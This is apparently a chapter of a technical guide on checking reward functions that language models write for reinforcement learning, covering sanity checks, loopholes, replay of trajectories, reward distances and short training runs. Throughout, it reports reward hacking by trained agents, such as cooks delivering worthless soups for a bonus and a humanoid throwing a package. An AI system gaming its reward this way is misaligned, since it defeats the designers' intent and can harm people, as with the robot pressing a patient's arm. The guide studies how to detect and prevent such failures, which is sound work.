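The list also helps the reviewer find gaps and overlaps. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions. One is to look for outcomes that no term measures, such as passenger comfort in a reward for fast progress. Another is to look for outcomes that several terms measure, such as damage to the car, which is counted twice if the reward penalises both collisions and repair costs.

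### Check the code and its labels

A program can run some checks on the code. When searching for rewards for mathematical reasoning, Ahmadi and colleagues reject code that imports anything outside a short list, and run the rest with most built-in functions removed and access to only a few tools. They then call the function once on dummy input to confirm that it returns the right number of scores.

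These checks make the code safer to run, but they don't cover what it rewards. Three of the rewards that passed them led to failed training runs, with F1 scores below 0.2. Ahmadi and colleagues blame large penalties that applied whether or not the answer was correct.

A label can also misdescribe the code behind it. The best single reward from the same search is called `thinking_steps_count`, but it counts only non-empty lines. One sentence split over three lines gets the full 3 points, and so does the same line written three times.

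To test a label, the reviewer can write a few inputs on which the label and the code might disagree. For example, if `near_goal` uses the straight-line distance, it may be close to 1 for an agent on the wrong side of a wall. The reviewer needs to test each fixed feature only once. A module can also be tested on its own, but the reviewer has to repeat the test whenever the language model changes the module's code. The terms of a free-form program may share variables and memory, so the reviewer may have to retest the whole function for every version.

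The reviewer also needs to read the code around the reward function. This code determines whether the function's output is added to the existing reward as a shaping term or replaces it, whether it enters as a difference of potentials, and whether anything clips that difference. Knox and colleagues count shaping as a fault unless the designer follows a known safe method or has a persuasive argument that it is harmless. They surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 clearly used shaping terms, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. Of the ten papers they examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed policy invariance.

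Knox and colleagues advise designers to reward outcomes, not ways of achieving them. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) seems to give the opposite advice, describing reward hacking as a reminder to specify how the agent should reach the outcome. A penalty for damaging the varnish follows both pieces of advice, because the damage is an outcome. But a reward for passing the pillar on the left would backfire if someone varnished the left side instead.

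### Work out how much each term can pay

A small number in the code can add up to a large total. The table shows this for Claude Haiku 4.5's free-form program, as adapted to the key-and-door task. All totals are discounted to the start of the episode.

| Term | Payment | Total on the 20-step solution | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1, once | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Picking up the key | 0.20, once | 0.19 | 0.19 |
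| Opening the door | 0.25, once | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Having the key | 0.01 per step | 0.14 | 0.96 |

The bonus for having the key is the smallest number in the program, but it can add up to the largest total. The agent can collect all of it only by never finishing the task. With the two one-time bonuses, its total reward would then be about 1.377, just below the 1.385 for solving the task.

For a weighted sum of fixed features, the allowed ranges already give these limits. For modules, a few lines of code can set the limits by keeping each module's output within a stated range. In a free-form program, the reviewer has to find the highest value each expression can take, and some expressions, such as 1 / distance, have no maximum.

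The reviewer should then look for loops, in which the agent returns to an earlier situation and can collect the same reward again. Knox and colleagues call faults of this kind loopholes. Suppose an `approach` module with a weight of 0.02 pays for each square nearer to the target but subtracts nothing for moving away. An agent next to the goal can turn round, step away, turn back and step towards the goal again, without entering it if it starts one square further out. Each loop takes six steps, because every reversal needs two turns, and pays 0.02. Repeating it for ever is worth at most

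0.02 / (1 − 0.99^6) ≈ 0.34

which is much less than the reward for finishing. With a weight of 0.10, the loop would be worth about 1.71. Finishing would be worth no more than about 1.2 to an agent two squares from the goal, so the agent would do best by never finishing. A loop that pays is therefore a reason to do this calculation, and not always a reason to reject the reward.

In a small environment, a program can list every state and search for loops that let the agent collect reward repeatedly, as long as the state includes the reward function's memory. In a larger one, the reviewer can check the list of terms for rewarded events that the agent can undo and repeat. If the model only sets weights on fixed features and the surrounding code uses the weighted sum as a potential, no loop yields a gain in reward after discounting.

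### Replay recorded behaviour

A reward function is a program, so a reviewer can run it on recorded steps without training an agent. The simplest test compares two actions in the same state. For example, if the agent has the key and faces a locked door, the reward should be higher for opening the door than for waiting.

Comparing single steps can miss bonuses that add up. Suppose the agent earns a bonus of 0.02 for each step it has the key, which makes standing still forever the best behaviour. One step from the goal, finishing earns 1.02 and waiting earns 0.02, so the reward function passes a single-step comparison. The reviewer can find the fault only by comparing whole trajectories, including one in which the agent never finishes.

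Knox and colleagues apply this test to driving rewards by comparing two imagined trips. In one, the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They could calculate the returns for nine of the ten papers they examined closely, and seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

A further check measures how much risk a reward accepts. It finds the probability of success p at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

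G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where G is the return of each trip. In an example from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, the returns are 0 for staying parked, 10 for success and −50 for a crash. This gives p = 5/6, so the reward favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash.

Knox and colleagues converted this probability into kilometres per collision for the nine rewards. All nine permitted more frequent collisions than the paper's rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, although one was for a racing game. Even the strictest would permit a car to crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers. A heavy collision penalty could teach an untrained agent never to move, but Knox and colleagues suggest that designers can avoid this by starting from a better policy or raising the penalty gradually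 to its true value.

To summarise many comparisons, Muslimani and colleagues use a score based on how a person and a reward rank the same trajectories. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

The driving example also includes a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, for an average return of 4. The reward ranks this policy above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. A fairly high score can hide one disagreement that matters more than all the other pairs, so the reviewer should also look at the pairs individually.

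The trajectories should start in the same situation, because potential-based shaping could otherwise change how they rank. They should also differ widely in behaviour. In the small grid that Muslimani and colleagues tested, scores from 12 varied trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200.

Replay needs only the reward's output, so it works for all three formats, but a failure is easier to trace when the terms are separate. With fixed features, the reviewer can compare the discounted total of each feature in the two trajectories. If every total is the same, a feature is missing. With modules or a free-form program, the reviewer can make a similar comparison if the code logs each term separately.

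Choosing the right trajectories remains difficult. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from the manual checks of Knox and colleagues. It argues that checking by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving, and suggests using programs that generate critical traffic situations.

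### Measuring incentives in a cooking game

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) builds a replay check into a language model's search for rewards. One of its tests is Forced Coordination, a layout of the cooking game Overcooked in which a counter separates two simulated cooks, so one has to pass ingredients and dishes to the other. Only a soup with three onions earns the task reward of 20, but the cooks can start cooking with fewer.

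The language model writes a program with between 1 and 12 named terms in a restricted version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Automatic checks confirm that the output has the required structure, that the same input always gives the same output, and that all values are finite and not too large. The training code then calculates each cook's reward as

task reward / 2 + clip(b_1 + b_2 + …, −8, 8)

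where b_1, b_2 and so on are the terms for that cook. It also logs how much the clipping changed the sum, so a reviewer can reconcile the separate terms with the reward that the cook received. The bounds don't make these terms policy invariant, which is one reason to examine the incentives they create.

Urgun and Gungor do this with an "incentive module", a fixed program that they write for each task before the search. Unlike the reward modules in MLREF, it is a test program. It takes a recorded state and simulates the next step twice, once with one cook using whatever is in front of it and once with that cook staying still. The second cook stays still both times. The first cook should get a higher reward for acting than for staying still if it starts or collects a correct soup, and a lower reward if it starts an incomplete soup or collects a worthless one.

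The game's built-in shaping fails this test. It gives a reward of 5 for picking up any cooked soup, so the difference for a worthless soup is +5, and it neither rewards nor penalizes starting an incomplete one. Agents trained on it learned to exploit the bonus. In 150 test episodes they delivered 407 soups, all invalid, and 386 of these contained a single onion.

The language model used these measurements to repair the reward over two rounds. The returns below come from one training run each:

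| Reward | Difference for starting an incomplete soup | Difference for picking up a worthless soup | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Round 1: penalties for both mistakes | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| Round 1: shared credit for placing ingredients | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| Round 2: corrected pickup reward | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Round 2: the same, plus credit for the supplier of a correct soup | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 |

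Penalising both mistakes gave the right signs, but the cooks delivered nothing. The next version gave the cook who supplies the ingredients a share of the credit when the other cook puts them in the pot. It reached a return of 110.7, even though its sign for worthless soups was slightly wrong. Checking the signs can therefore reveal a bad incentive, but not whether the reward gives the agents enough help to learn.

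Urgun and Gungor confirmed in a separate experiment that the division of credit mattered. They gave all the credit for placing ingredients to the cook at the pot, while keeping the team's total for each event the same, and the final reward's task return fell from about 68 to 0.4. When teammates learn from separate rewards, the reviewer's list of terms should include which agent receives each reward.

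To test the incentive module itself, Urgun and Gungor gave the same language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the same tools and search budget with and without it. They also ran a search modelled on Eureka. The table shows average returns after retraining on five new seeds:

| Reward | Forced Coordination | Separate kitchens | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Search modelled on Eureka | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
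| Agent without the incentive module | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Agent with the incentive module | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

In the foraging task, two agents must collect each piece of food together. The incentive module showed that the human-written reward gave an average of 0.056 for steps that brought an agent closer to its nearest food but moved the team further from a shared target. The repaired reward subtracted 0.010 for such steps.

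The gain in the layout with separate kitchens is small, because the agent without the incentive module found and fixed the same problem with invalid soups. The gap of 49.9 in Forced Coordination is large but uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.9 to 93.9 that reflects only the variation between five training seeds. Urgun and Gungor ran each search once per condition, and such searches vary a lot, so a second search without the incentive module might have done much better. The agent with the module was also told to look for bad incentives, which may explain part of its advantage. With twice as much training, its reward was only slightly ahead of the Eureka-style one, at 168.0 against 163.1.

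The method also depends on people knowing in advance which mistakes to measure. An incentive module for the key-and-door task would not detect the damage to the varnish unless its designer had thought to check for it.

### Compare reward functions without training

Two reward functions can look different and still rank all policies in the same way, for example when they differ only by potential-based shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

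C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, each drawn independently from chosen distributions. Adding a potential-based term to R doesn't change the result. If m is the average potential, the added term contributes

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(γm − Φ(s′)) − (γm − Φ(s)) − γ(γm − m) = 0

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a set of possible steps, and converts it to a distance:

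D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the distance.

A reviewer can use EPIC to compare the task reward with a version that includes a shaping term. A distance of 0 over all possible steps means that both rewards have the same optimal policies, however complicated the code is. The theory assumes that episodes never end, so the reviewer must also check that the shaping term's potential is 0 where an episode ends. If the reward function keeps memory between steps, the state has to include that memory.

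A small distance above 0 is less reassuring. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent trained to optimality on reward B loses at most

16K·‖R_A‖·D / (1 − γ)

of its return under reward A. ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the rewards in A, and K is larger when the set of steps poorly covers what the optimal policies do. Even if both equal 1, a distance of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 guarantees only a loss of at most 16.

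The choice of steps also changes the measured distance in practice. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except for a large bonus at a place that agents rarely visit. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on steps from a random policy, but 0.397 on steps from both random and expert policies. Agents trained on Mirage did very badly, so the small distance was misleading.

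*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance also ignores changes that move reward between possible next states without changing the average. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of falling through a trapdoor before the goal. In this environment, STARC treats a reward of 1 for reaching the goal as equivalent to a reward of 0.5 for the attempt, whatever happens. EPIC treats these rewards as different, which is useful if someone might later repair the trapdoor.

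One way to calculate the standard form for STARC is

c(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

where S′ is the next state that the environment produces and V(s) is the expected return of some fixed policy from state s. The policy can be completely random. The method then divides the result by a measure of its size and calculates the distance between the two standardised rewards.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same way. If reward 2 rates policy π_2 at least as highly as π_1, then the loss under reward 1 from choosing π_2 is at most

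U·(highest return − lowest return)·d

where d is the distance, both returns are under reward 1, and U is a constant that depends on the environment. They also prove that a larger distance means a larger worst-case loss, up to another constant. EPIC's bound instead grows with the size of the individual rewards, which a large potential can inflate without affecting any decision.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones. It was harder to estimate for a simulated robot arm, where the estimate for two equivalent rewards was about 0.90. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, but a reviewer who rejected everything above 0.1 would have rejected a harmless shaping term.

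Both distances compare two rewards, so they can measure how much a new version differs from an old one in any of the three formats. They can't show whether the language model's reward is correct if that reward is the only definition of the task.

### Simplify a reward before reading it

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use the same equivalence to make a single reward easier to read. Their method searches for a potential Φ that makes

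r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

as simple as possible. One version looks for a reward that is close to 0 on most steps, and another for one that changes little from step to step. The method uses only the reward's output, so the code can be as complicated as its author likes.

For the key-and-door program, a useful potential is easy to find by hand. Let Φ be 1 after the agent has picked up the key, and 0 before that and at the end of the episode:

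| Step | Reward as written | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| Opening the door | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Reaching the goal | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Any other step after getting the key | 0.01 | 0 |

The equivalent reward is mainly for picking up the key, with almost nothing for finishing, although the program as written seems to give its reward mainly for reaching the goal. If the bonus per step were 0.02, a potential of 2 would change the reward for reaching the goal to −0.98, and the reviewer would see immediately that the agent should never finish.

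Jenner and Gleave tested their method on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. They disguised the reward with various shaping terms, including random ones, and the method recovered something close to the original. It worked less well on rewards that a learning algorithm had inferred from examples or preferences. These rewards often remained noisy, and because shaping alone couldn't account for the noise, it probably reflected real errors in the learned rewards.

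Agents may learn at different speeds from two equivalent rewards, so the reviewer should read the simplified version but train with the original. The method is most useful for free-form programs and for modules that interact. A weighted sum of fixed features is already short, but simplifying it can still show what the weights reward over time.

### Keep a record of versions

Every version needs a record of the reward, the audit results and the reason for the change. The record should also include the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a time step. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely described all of these. Their remaining check is for trial-and-error design, in which people adjust the reward until one particular agent behaves well. All eight papers whose authors described their design process had rewards designed this way.

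The record of a reward function should include the training settings, because a note that the reward "worked" is of little use without them. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested 5,196 reward functions for a simulated agent that has to find food and water. The rewards' rankings by task performance were largely uncorrelated between settings. Two rewards did well with a discount factor of 0.8 but badly with 0.99.

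With fixed-feature weights, two versions of a reward may differ by a single number, but the record also has to identify the version of the feature code, because the same weights on rescaled features give a different reward. For modules, the record should include the code as well as the names, because a rewritten module may keep its name. For free-form programs, a reviewer can compare the text of two versions, but even a short edit may change which behaviour scores highest. It helps to keep a set of recorded trajectories, listed in the order the reward should rank them, and to rescore them after every change.

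### How well people predict behaviour from a reward

Few studies have tested whether people can predict an agent's behavior from its reward function. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water task. The participants also saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with videos. Given only the rewards and this ranking, they chose the reward that produced better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and six of the 11 did no better than chance.

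When participants also saw the score for how well each reward matched the expert's ranking, they chose correctly 93% of the time. Adding a diagram of the two rankings raised this to 95%. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". The study was small. The researchers also chose some of the rewards because they were likely to mislead, so people may do better on ordinary ones. The comparison doesn't include the work of producing the expert's ranking.

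Writing a reward seems to be just as hard. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to design one for the same task by setting only four numbers, one for each combination of being hungry or not and thirsty or not. 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose optimal policy didn't do what they intended. They tended to judge how good each situation was on its own and overlooked how the rewards would add up over an episode. They made these mistakes even though the four numbers, much like fixed-feature weights, had clear labels and a simple meaning.

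Neither study compares weights with modules or free-form programs, and neither uses rewards written by a language model. The claim that named weights are easier to audit therefore rests mainly on how easy they are to read. Reading the weights helps people spot a wrong sign or a missing feature, but the participants who could also see how each reward ranked actual behaviour made far better choices.

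## Checking a reward by the behaviour it trains

A reviewer can only replay behaviour that somebody has recorded or thought of, and a learning agent may find something else. A reward can also pass these checks and still teach the agent very little. In the Overcooked study, a reward with the right sign for both measured mistakes led to no deliveries. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used EPIC to measure the distance between generated rewards and each environment's own reward. That distance had almost no relation to the trained agents' scores, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on ten manipulation tasks and 0.08 on four movement tasks.

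To test a reward directly, the reviewer trains a new agent on it for a fraction of the usual time and looks at what the agent has learned to do.

### How first attempts fail

Wang and colleagues examined reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for MiniGrid, a set of grid tasks that includes DoorKey. The most damaging common fault was reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One reward function for an 8 × 8 DoorKey grid gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time.

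Another common fault was misreading the interface. In MiniGrid, action 0 means "turn left", but a program may treat it as a direction on the map. Such a program runs without an error but rewards the wrong thing. How often this happens depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt described every action and every available quantity, all the programs that Wang and colleagues evaluated passed an automatic check for such errors.

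Less often, the bonuses were too small to help. Weak shaping is hard to recognise even after training, because the agent may have failed for another reason.

### A loop of short runs

Wang and colleagues train an agent on each new reward for 500 episodes, using a standard learning algorithm called PPO. Three rules then look for signs of trouble:

| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | Average return on the written reward above 0.5, success below 20% |
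| Shaping may be too weak | Average return below 0.1, success below 10% |
| Learning has stalled | Success between 10% and 70%, and up by less than 5 points, after more than 1,000 episodes |

The language model receives its previous code, the success rate, the average return, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes. It revises the reward up to three times, stopping early if success reaches 95%. A new agent then trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes. The rule for stalled learning never applies, because the short runs end after 500 episodes.

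One example starts from the DoorKey program with a bonus of 0.01 per step for holding the key. The agent trained with this reward succeeded 29% of the time in a short training run. The language model removed that bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further across the grid than before, which raised success to 67%. Larger bonuses for the key and the door, and more rewards for exploring, raised it to 78%. The final version dropped the exploration rewards and added a penalty for being stuck for 60 steps. After full training, its agent succeeded 99% of the time.

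Both active rules can issue a warning only if the success rate is below 20%. If they used the rates above, the model made all these repairs without any warning.

The table shows average success over ten seeds for five of the nine grid tasks:

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor: find a key and use it | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
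| UnlockPickup: open a door and pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap: cross a strip of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms: find the goal | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped most on tasks with clear stages that a program can detect. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did better without shaping.

### What produced the improvement

The revised rewards had several advantages over the first attempts, including more training episodes, more calls to the language model and a better prompt. Wang and colleagues ran further experiments to separate these:

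| Procedure | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| First attempt, with as many episodes as the full method | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three first attempts, chosen by short runs | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision using only the success rate and average return | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision using these and the fixed list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Full method, including warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

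The fixed list accounts for much of the gain. Adding the warnings raised success by another 10 and 16 points, but with ten seeds these differences could easily be due to chance. On KeyCorridor, asking the model for a better reward without saying what might be wrong gave a lower average than keeping the first attempt.

A stricter test included the full interface description and the list of mistakes in the first prompt too. Each revision then started from the same first attempt it was compared with.

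| Language model | DoorKey, first attempt | DoorKey, revised | KeyCorridor, first attempt | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correcting for six tests. The strongest case is Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where revision helped on four seeds and made no difference on the other six. Ten seeds are too few to rule out a useful effect, but much of the large gain in the earlier comparison clearly came from the prompt.

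Wang and colleagues also tried a simple search with the same number of model calls and training episodes. Haiku wrote two rewards, the researchers used short runs to pick the better one, and Haiku then wrote two revisions of it without any warnings. The agents succeeded 98.4% of the time on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Both figures are higher than Haiku's in the table above, though again not significantly.

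The easiest improvement is therefore to describe the interface completely and list the common mistakes before the model writes a reward function. Short training runs are then useful for choosing between candidate reward functions, whether or not the model receives a diagnosis.

### False alarms and noisy tests

The warning about reward hacking can also appear when an agent is making progress. Suppose a reward gives 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the door, and the agent has learned to earn both but has not yet found the goal. Its average return is 1.0 and its success rate is 0, which triggers the warning. With bonuses of 0.20 and 0.25, the same agent would average 0.45 and would not trigger it.

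Wang and colleagues suspect that false alarms of this kind did harm on KeyCorridor, where success rose from 71% to 100% when they removed the rule that produced them. But they used only three seeds, and differences of this size can evidently arise by chance. Removing the rule for stalled learning appeared to reduce success from 71% to 18%, even though that rule could not have produced a warning.

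The rule failed on two simulated robot tasks, running and hopping. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of 0 while the average return was around 2,000. The language model therefore received a warning about reward hacking in every round and removed parts of the reward that had been working. On the hopping task, the final return was 525, compared with 882 for an agent trained for the same number of episodes on the ordinary reward.

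For such tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with two others. One gives a warning if the average return in the second half of a short run is less than 90% of that in the first half, and the other gives a warning if the average changes by less than 5% between the halves. The false alarms stopped, but revision still brought no reliable improvement.

The number of short runs a reviewer needs depends on the task. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five rewards and five seeds. On DoorKey, the choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation in success, so even one run per reward is informative. For the hopping robot, it accounted for about 7%, so a single run could easily make the wrong reward look better. These estimates are rough, with intervals of 66% to 100% for DoorKey and 0% to 63% for the robot.

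The length of the run matters too. On KeyCorridor, final success was 49% with short runs of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800, again with three seeds.

### Rankings change as the agent improves

A short run usually starts with an untrained agent, which may be too unskilled to show the difference between two rewards. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead saves a partly trained agent and makes one copy for each candidate reward. Each copy trains a little further on its own reward, and *RHYVE* then ranks the copies by a common measure of success. Since all the copies start with the same policy and the same estimates of future reward, any differences between them come from the rewards or from chance.

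Wu and colleagues' main task is opening a cabinet with a robot arm, and they compare three candidate rewards, called A, B and C here. The table gives the most frequent winner and the share of repeated comparisons it won. They count a result as reliable if the winner wins at least 75% of the comparisons and its lead is clearly above 0.01.

| Updates before copying | 50 more updates | 100 more | 200 more | 400 more |
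|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A, 75% | A, 50% | A, 50% | A, 50% |
| 1,000 | B, 100% | C, 50% | C, 100%, reliable | C, 100%, reliable |
| 1,500 | B, 75%, reliable | B, 100%, reliable | C, 50% | C, 100%, reliable |
| 2,000 | B, 50% | B, 50% | C, 50% | C, 100% |

After 500 updates, A usually came first, but its lead was too small or too uncertain to count. An agent that can hardly open the cabinet scores close to zero under any reward. Longer comparisons became reliable sooner, but only five of the 16 results met the standard, and none of the results after 2,000 updates did. At 1,500 updates, training for 100 more updates reliably favoured B, while training for 400 more reliably favoured C. The results are therefore stronger evidence against trusting early rankings than for trusting later ones.

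Wu and colleagues also tested whether an agent should start with one reward and switch to another. They compared training on a reward close to the real task throughout with starting on a dense reward and switching after a short warm-up. The scores are averages over eight seeds:

| Procedure | Highest success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
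| The same, with extra training to match the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Dense reward, then a switch | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward, then a switch after twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Extra training closes most of the gap in peak score but none of the gap in final score. The evidence for switching is still weak, because it gave a higher peak than the task-like reward on only five of the eight seeds (p = 0.305). The successful warm-up also lasted only 50 units of training, while the comparisons first became reliable at 1,000. If both numbers count the same kind of update, the comparisons can't have determined when to switch.

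The benefit of switching between rewards written by language models varied with the set of candidates. Switching raised the highest score from 0.145 to 0.207 in one set and from 0.211 to 0.639 in another. Methods that kept changing to whichever reward had recently done best scored between 0.05 and 0.11 on the original three rewards, worse than never switching.

### What a one-time approval covers

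A test with an untrained agent mainly shows whether a reward gets learning started. Suppose a reviewer compares two versions of the key-and-door program, one with a bonus of 0.02 per step for holding the key and one without it. At first neither agent reaches the goal, so both have a success rate of 0. The version with the bonus may look better, because its agent learns to keep holding the key. Their success rates differ only once both agents regularly get through the door, when the agent without the bonus walks to the goal and the other stands still to keep collecting the bonus.

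Approval of a reward should name the learning algorithm, its settings and the stage of training that the test covered. The reviewer can save the agent when it begins to succeed and repeat the comparison from there. If the reward changes during training, the new version should be tested too. A late change can destroy what the agent has learned, as it did for the teams that Keddouri and colleagues retrained. If the language model supplies only a potential, a revision can't change the optimal policies, so the new test only has to check whether the agent still learns well.

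### Success by the wrong means

A high success rate doesn't show how the agent succeeded. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid robot instructed to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it to a target. When trained with a reward from Eureka, the robot threw the package. This counted as success because the fitness measure only checked where the package ended up.

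The RDA system adds a judge that looks at the agent's behaviour. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes several rewards. RDA trains an agent on each reward, and GPT-5 examines images from recorded episodes and scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with a written explanation. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score. GPT-5 then rewrites the subtask that caused the most trouble, if any, and revises the reward.

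In one round, the robot pushed the package with its chest. GPT-5 then scaled the reward for forward motion by the contact of whichever hand was touching the package less, so a robot that used one hand or none got nothing for moving the package.

Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well each finished agent's behaviour followed the instruction, using five videos per agent and rating each video four times. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

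| Tasks and reward | Follows the instruction | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks, RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 12 tabletop tasks, Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks, written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid tasks, RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks, Eureka | 0.47 | 0.52 |

On the package task, RDA reached full success early, when its rating for following the instruction was only 0.30. Further rounds raised the rating to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. The success rate alone could not have guided this improvement, because it was already at its maximum.

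The comparison is biased towards RDA, because one OpenAI model guided its search and another graded the result, while Eureka received no such feedback. Lee and colleagues report no human ratings to check the grades against. The judge inside RDA also receives the reward code and the value of each term, and is instructed to use those values as evidence. A term called `reward_hand_contact` that measured the wrong thing could therefore mislead the judge as well as the agent. It would be safer to give the judge the instruction, the video and independent measurements, but not the reward under test.

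Judging behaviour from video also has limits. For *A Bird's-Eye View*, two of the researchers rated recordings of trained agents. Their ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on tabletop tasks, but only at 0.36 on tasks that involve helping a patient and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Speed and contact force are hard to see on video. The raters also agreed less about whether behaviour looked natural (0.54) than about whether the agent had completed the task (0.83). In some clips, the camera angle hid the result. A vision-language model scored these clips anyway, and people noticed the problem only when they looked at the clips themselves.

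### Rewards fitted to one learner or one measure

A reward may work only with the learner it was tuned for, as Booth and colleagues found in the food-and-water task. They compared how the rewards ranked under different learner settings, using a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. They also tested 107 rewards with four learning algorithms, and agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to a score of about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

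The 30 experts in the same study often picked a reward that was worse than one they had already tried. The researchers could assess 22 of them for this kind of overfitting, and found it in 15. Their definition is broad, because it counts any case where an earlier reward did clearly better than the submitted one with any of three standard algorithms, even if the expert had used a different algorithm. But the gap could be very large. One participant tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm, then submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

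A reward can also work in one layout of the environment and fail in another. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 had the intended optimal policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. A longer walk gives the agent more time to collect reward on the way, which can make stopping worthwhile. Short runs of the key-and-door task should therefore include both small and large grids.

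Rewards built from fixed features can still overfit. The food-and-water rewards consist of only four numbers, and the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues traced to trial and error were weighted sums.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once to help a particular learner. The task reward stays fixed and is used to grade every agent, while the shaping term may change with the algorithm. This keeps comparisons between algorithms fair.

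A fixed measure can still be a poor one. In *A Bird's-Eye View*, nine of 67 humanoid agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well. In another task, a robot scored highly for scratching a patient's itch, even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A separate measure of the patient's preferences gave it a low score. The search for a reward should leave at least one separate measure unused, so that the reviewer can apply it to the finished agent.

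### An order of checks

Cheap checks should come first, since each one may save a training run. The order is much the same for all three formats, but the work differs:

| Step | Fixed-feature weights | Reward modules | Free-form program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the answer | Validate names and ranges | Test each new or changed module alone | Run the code in isolation on sample inputs |
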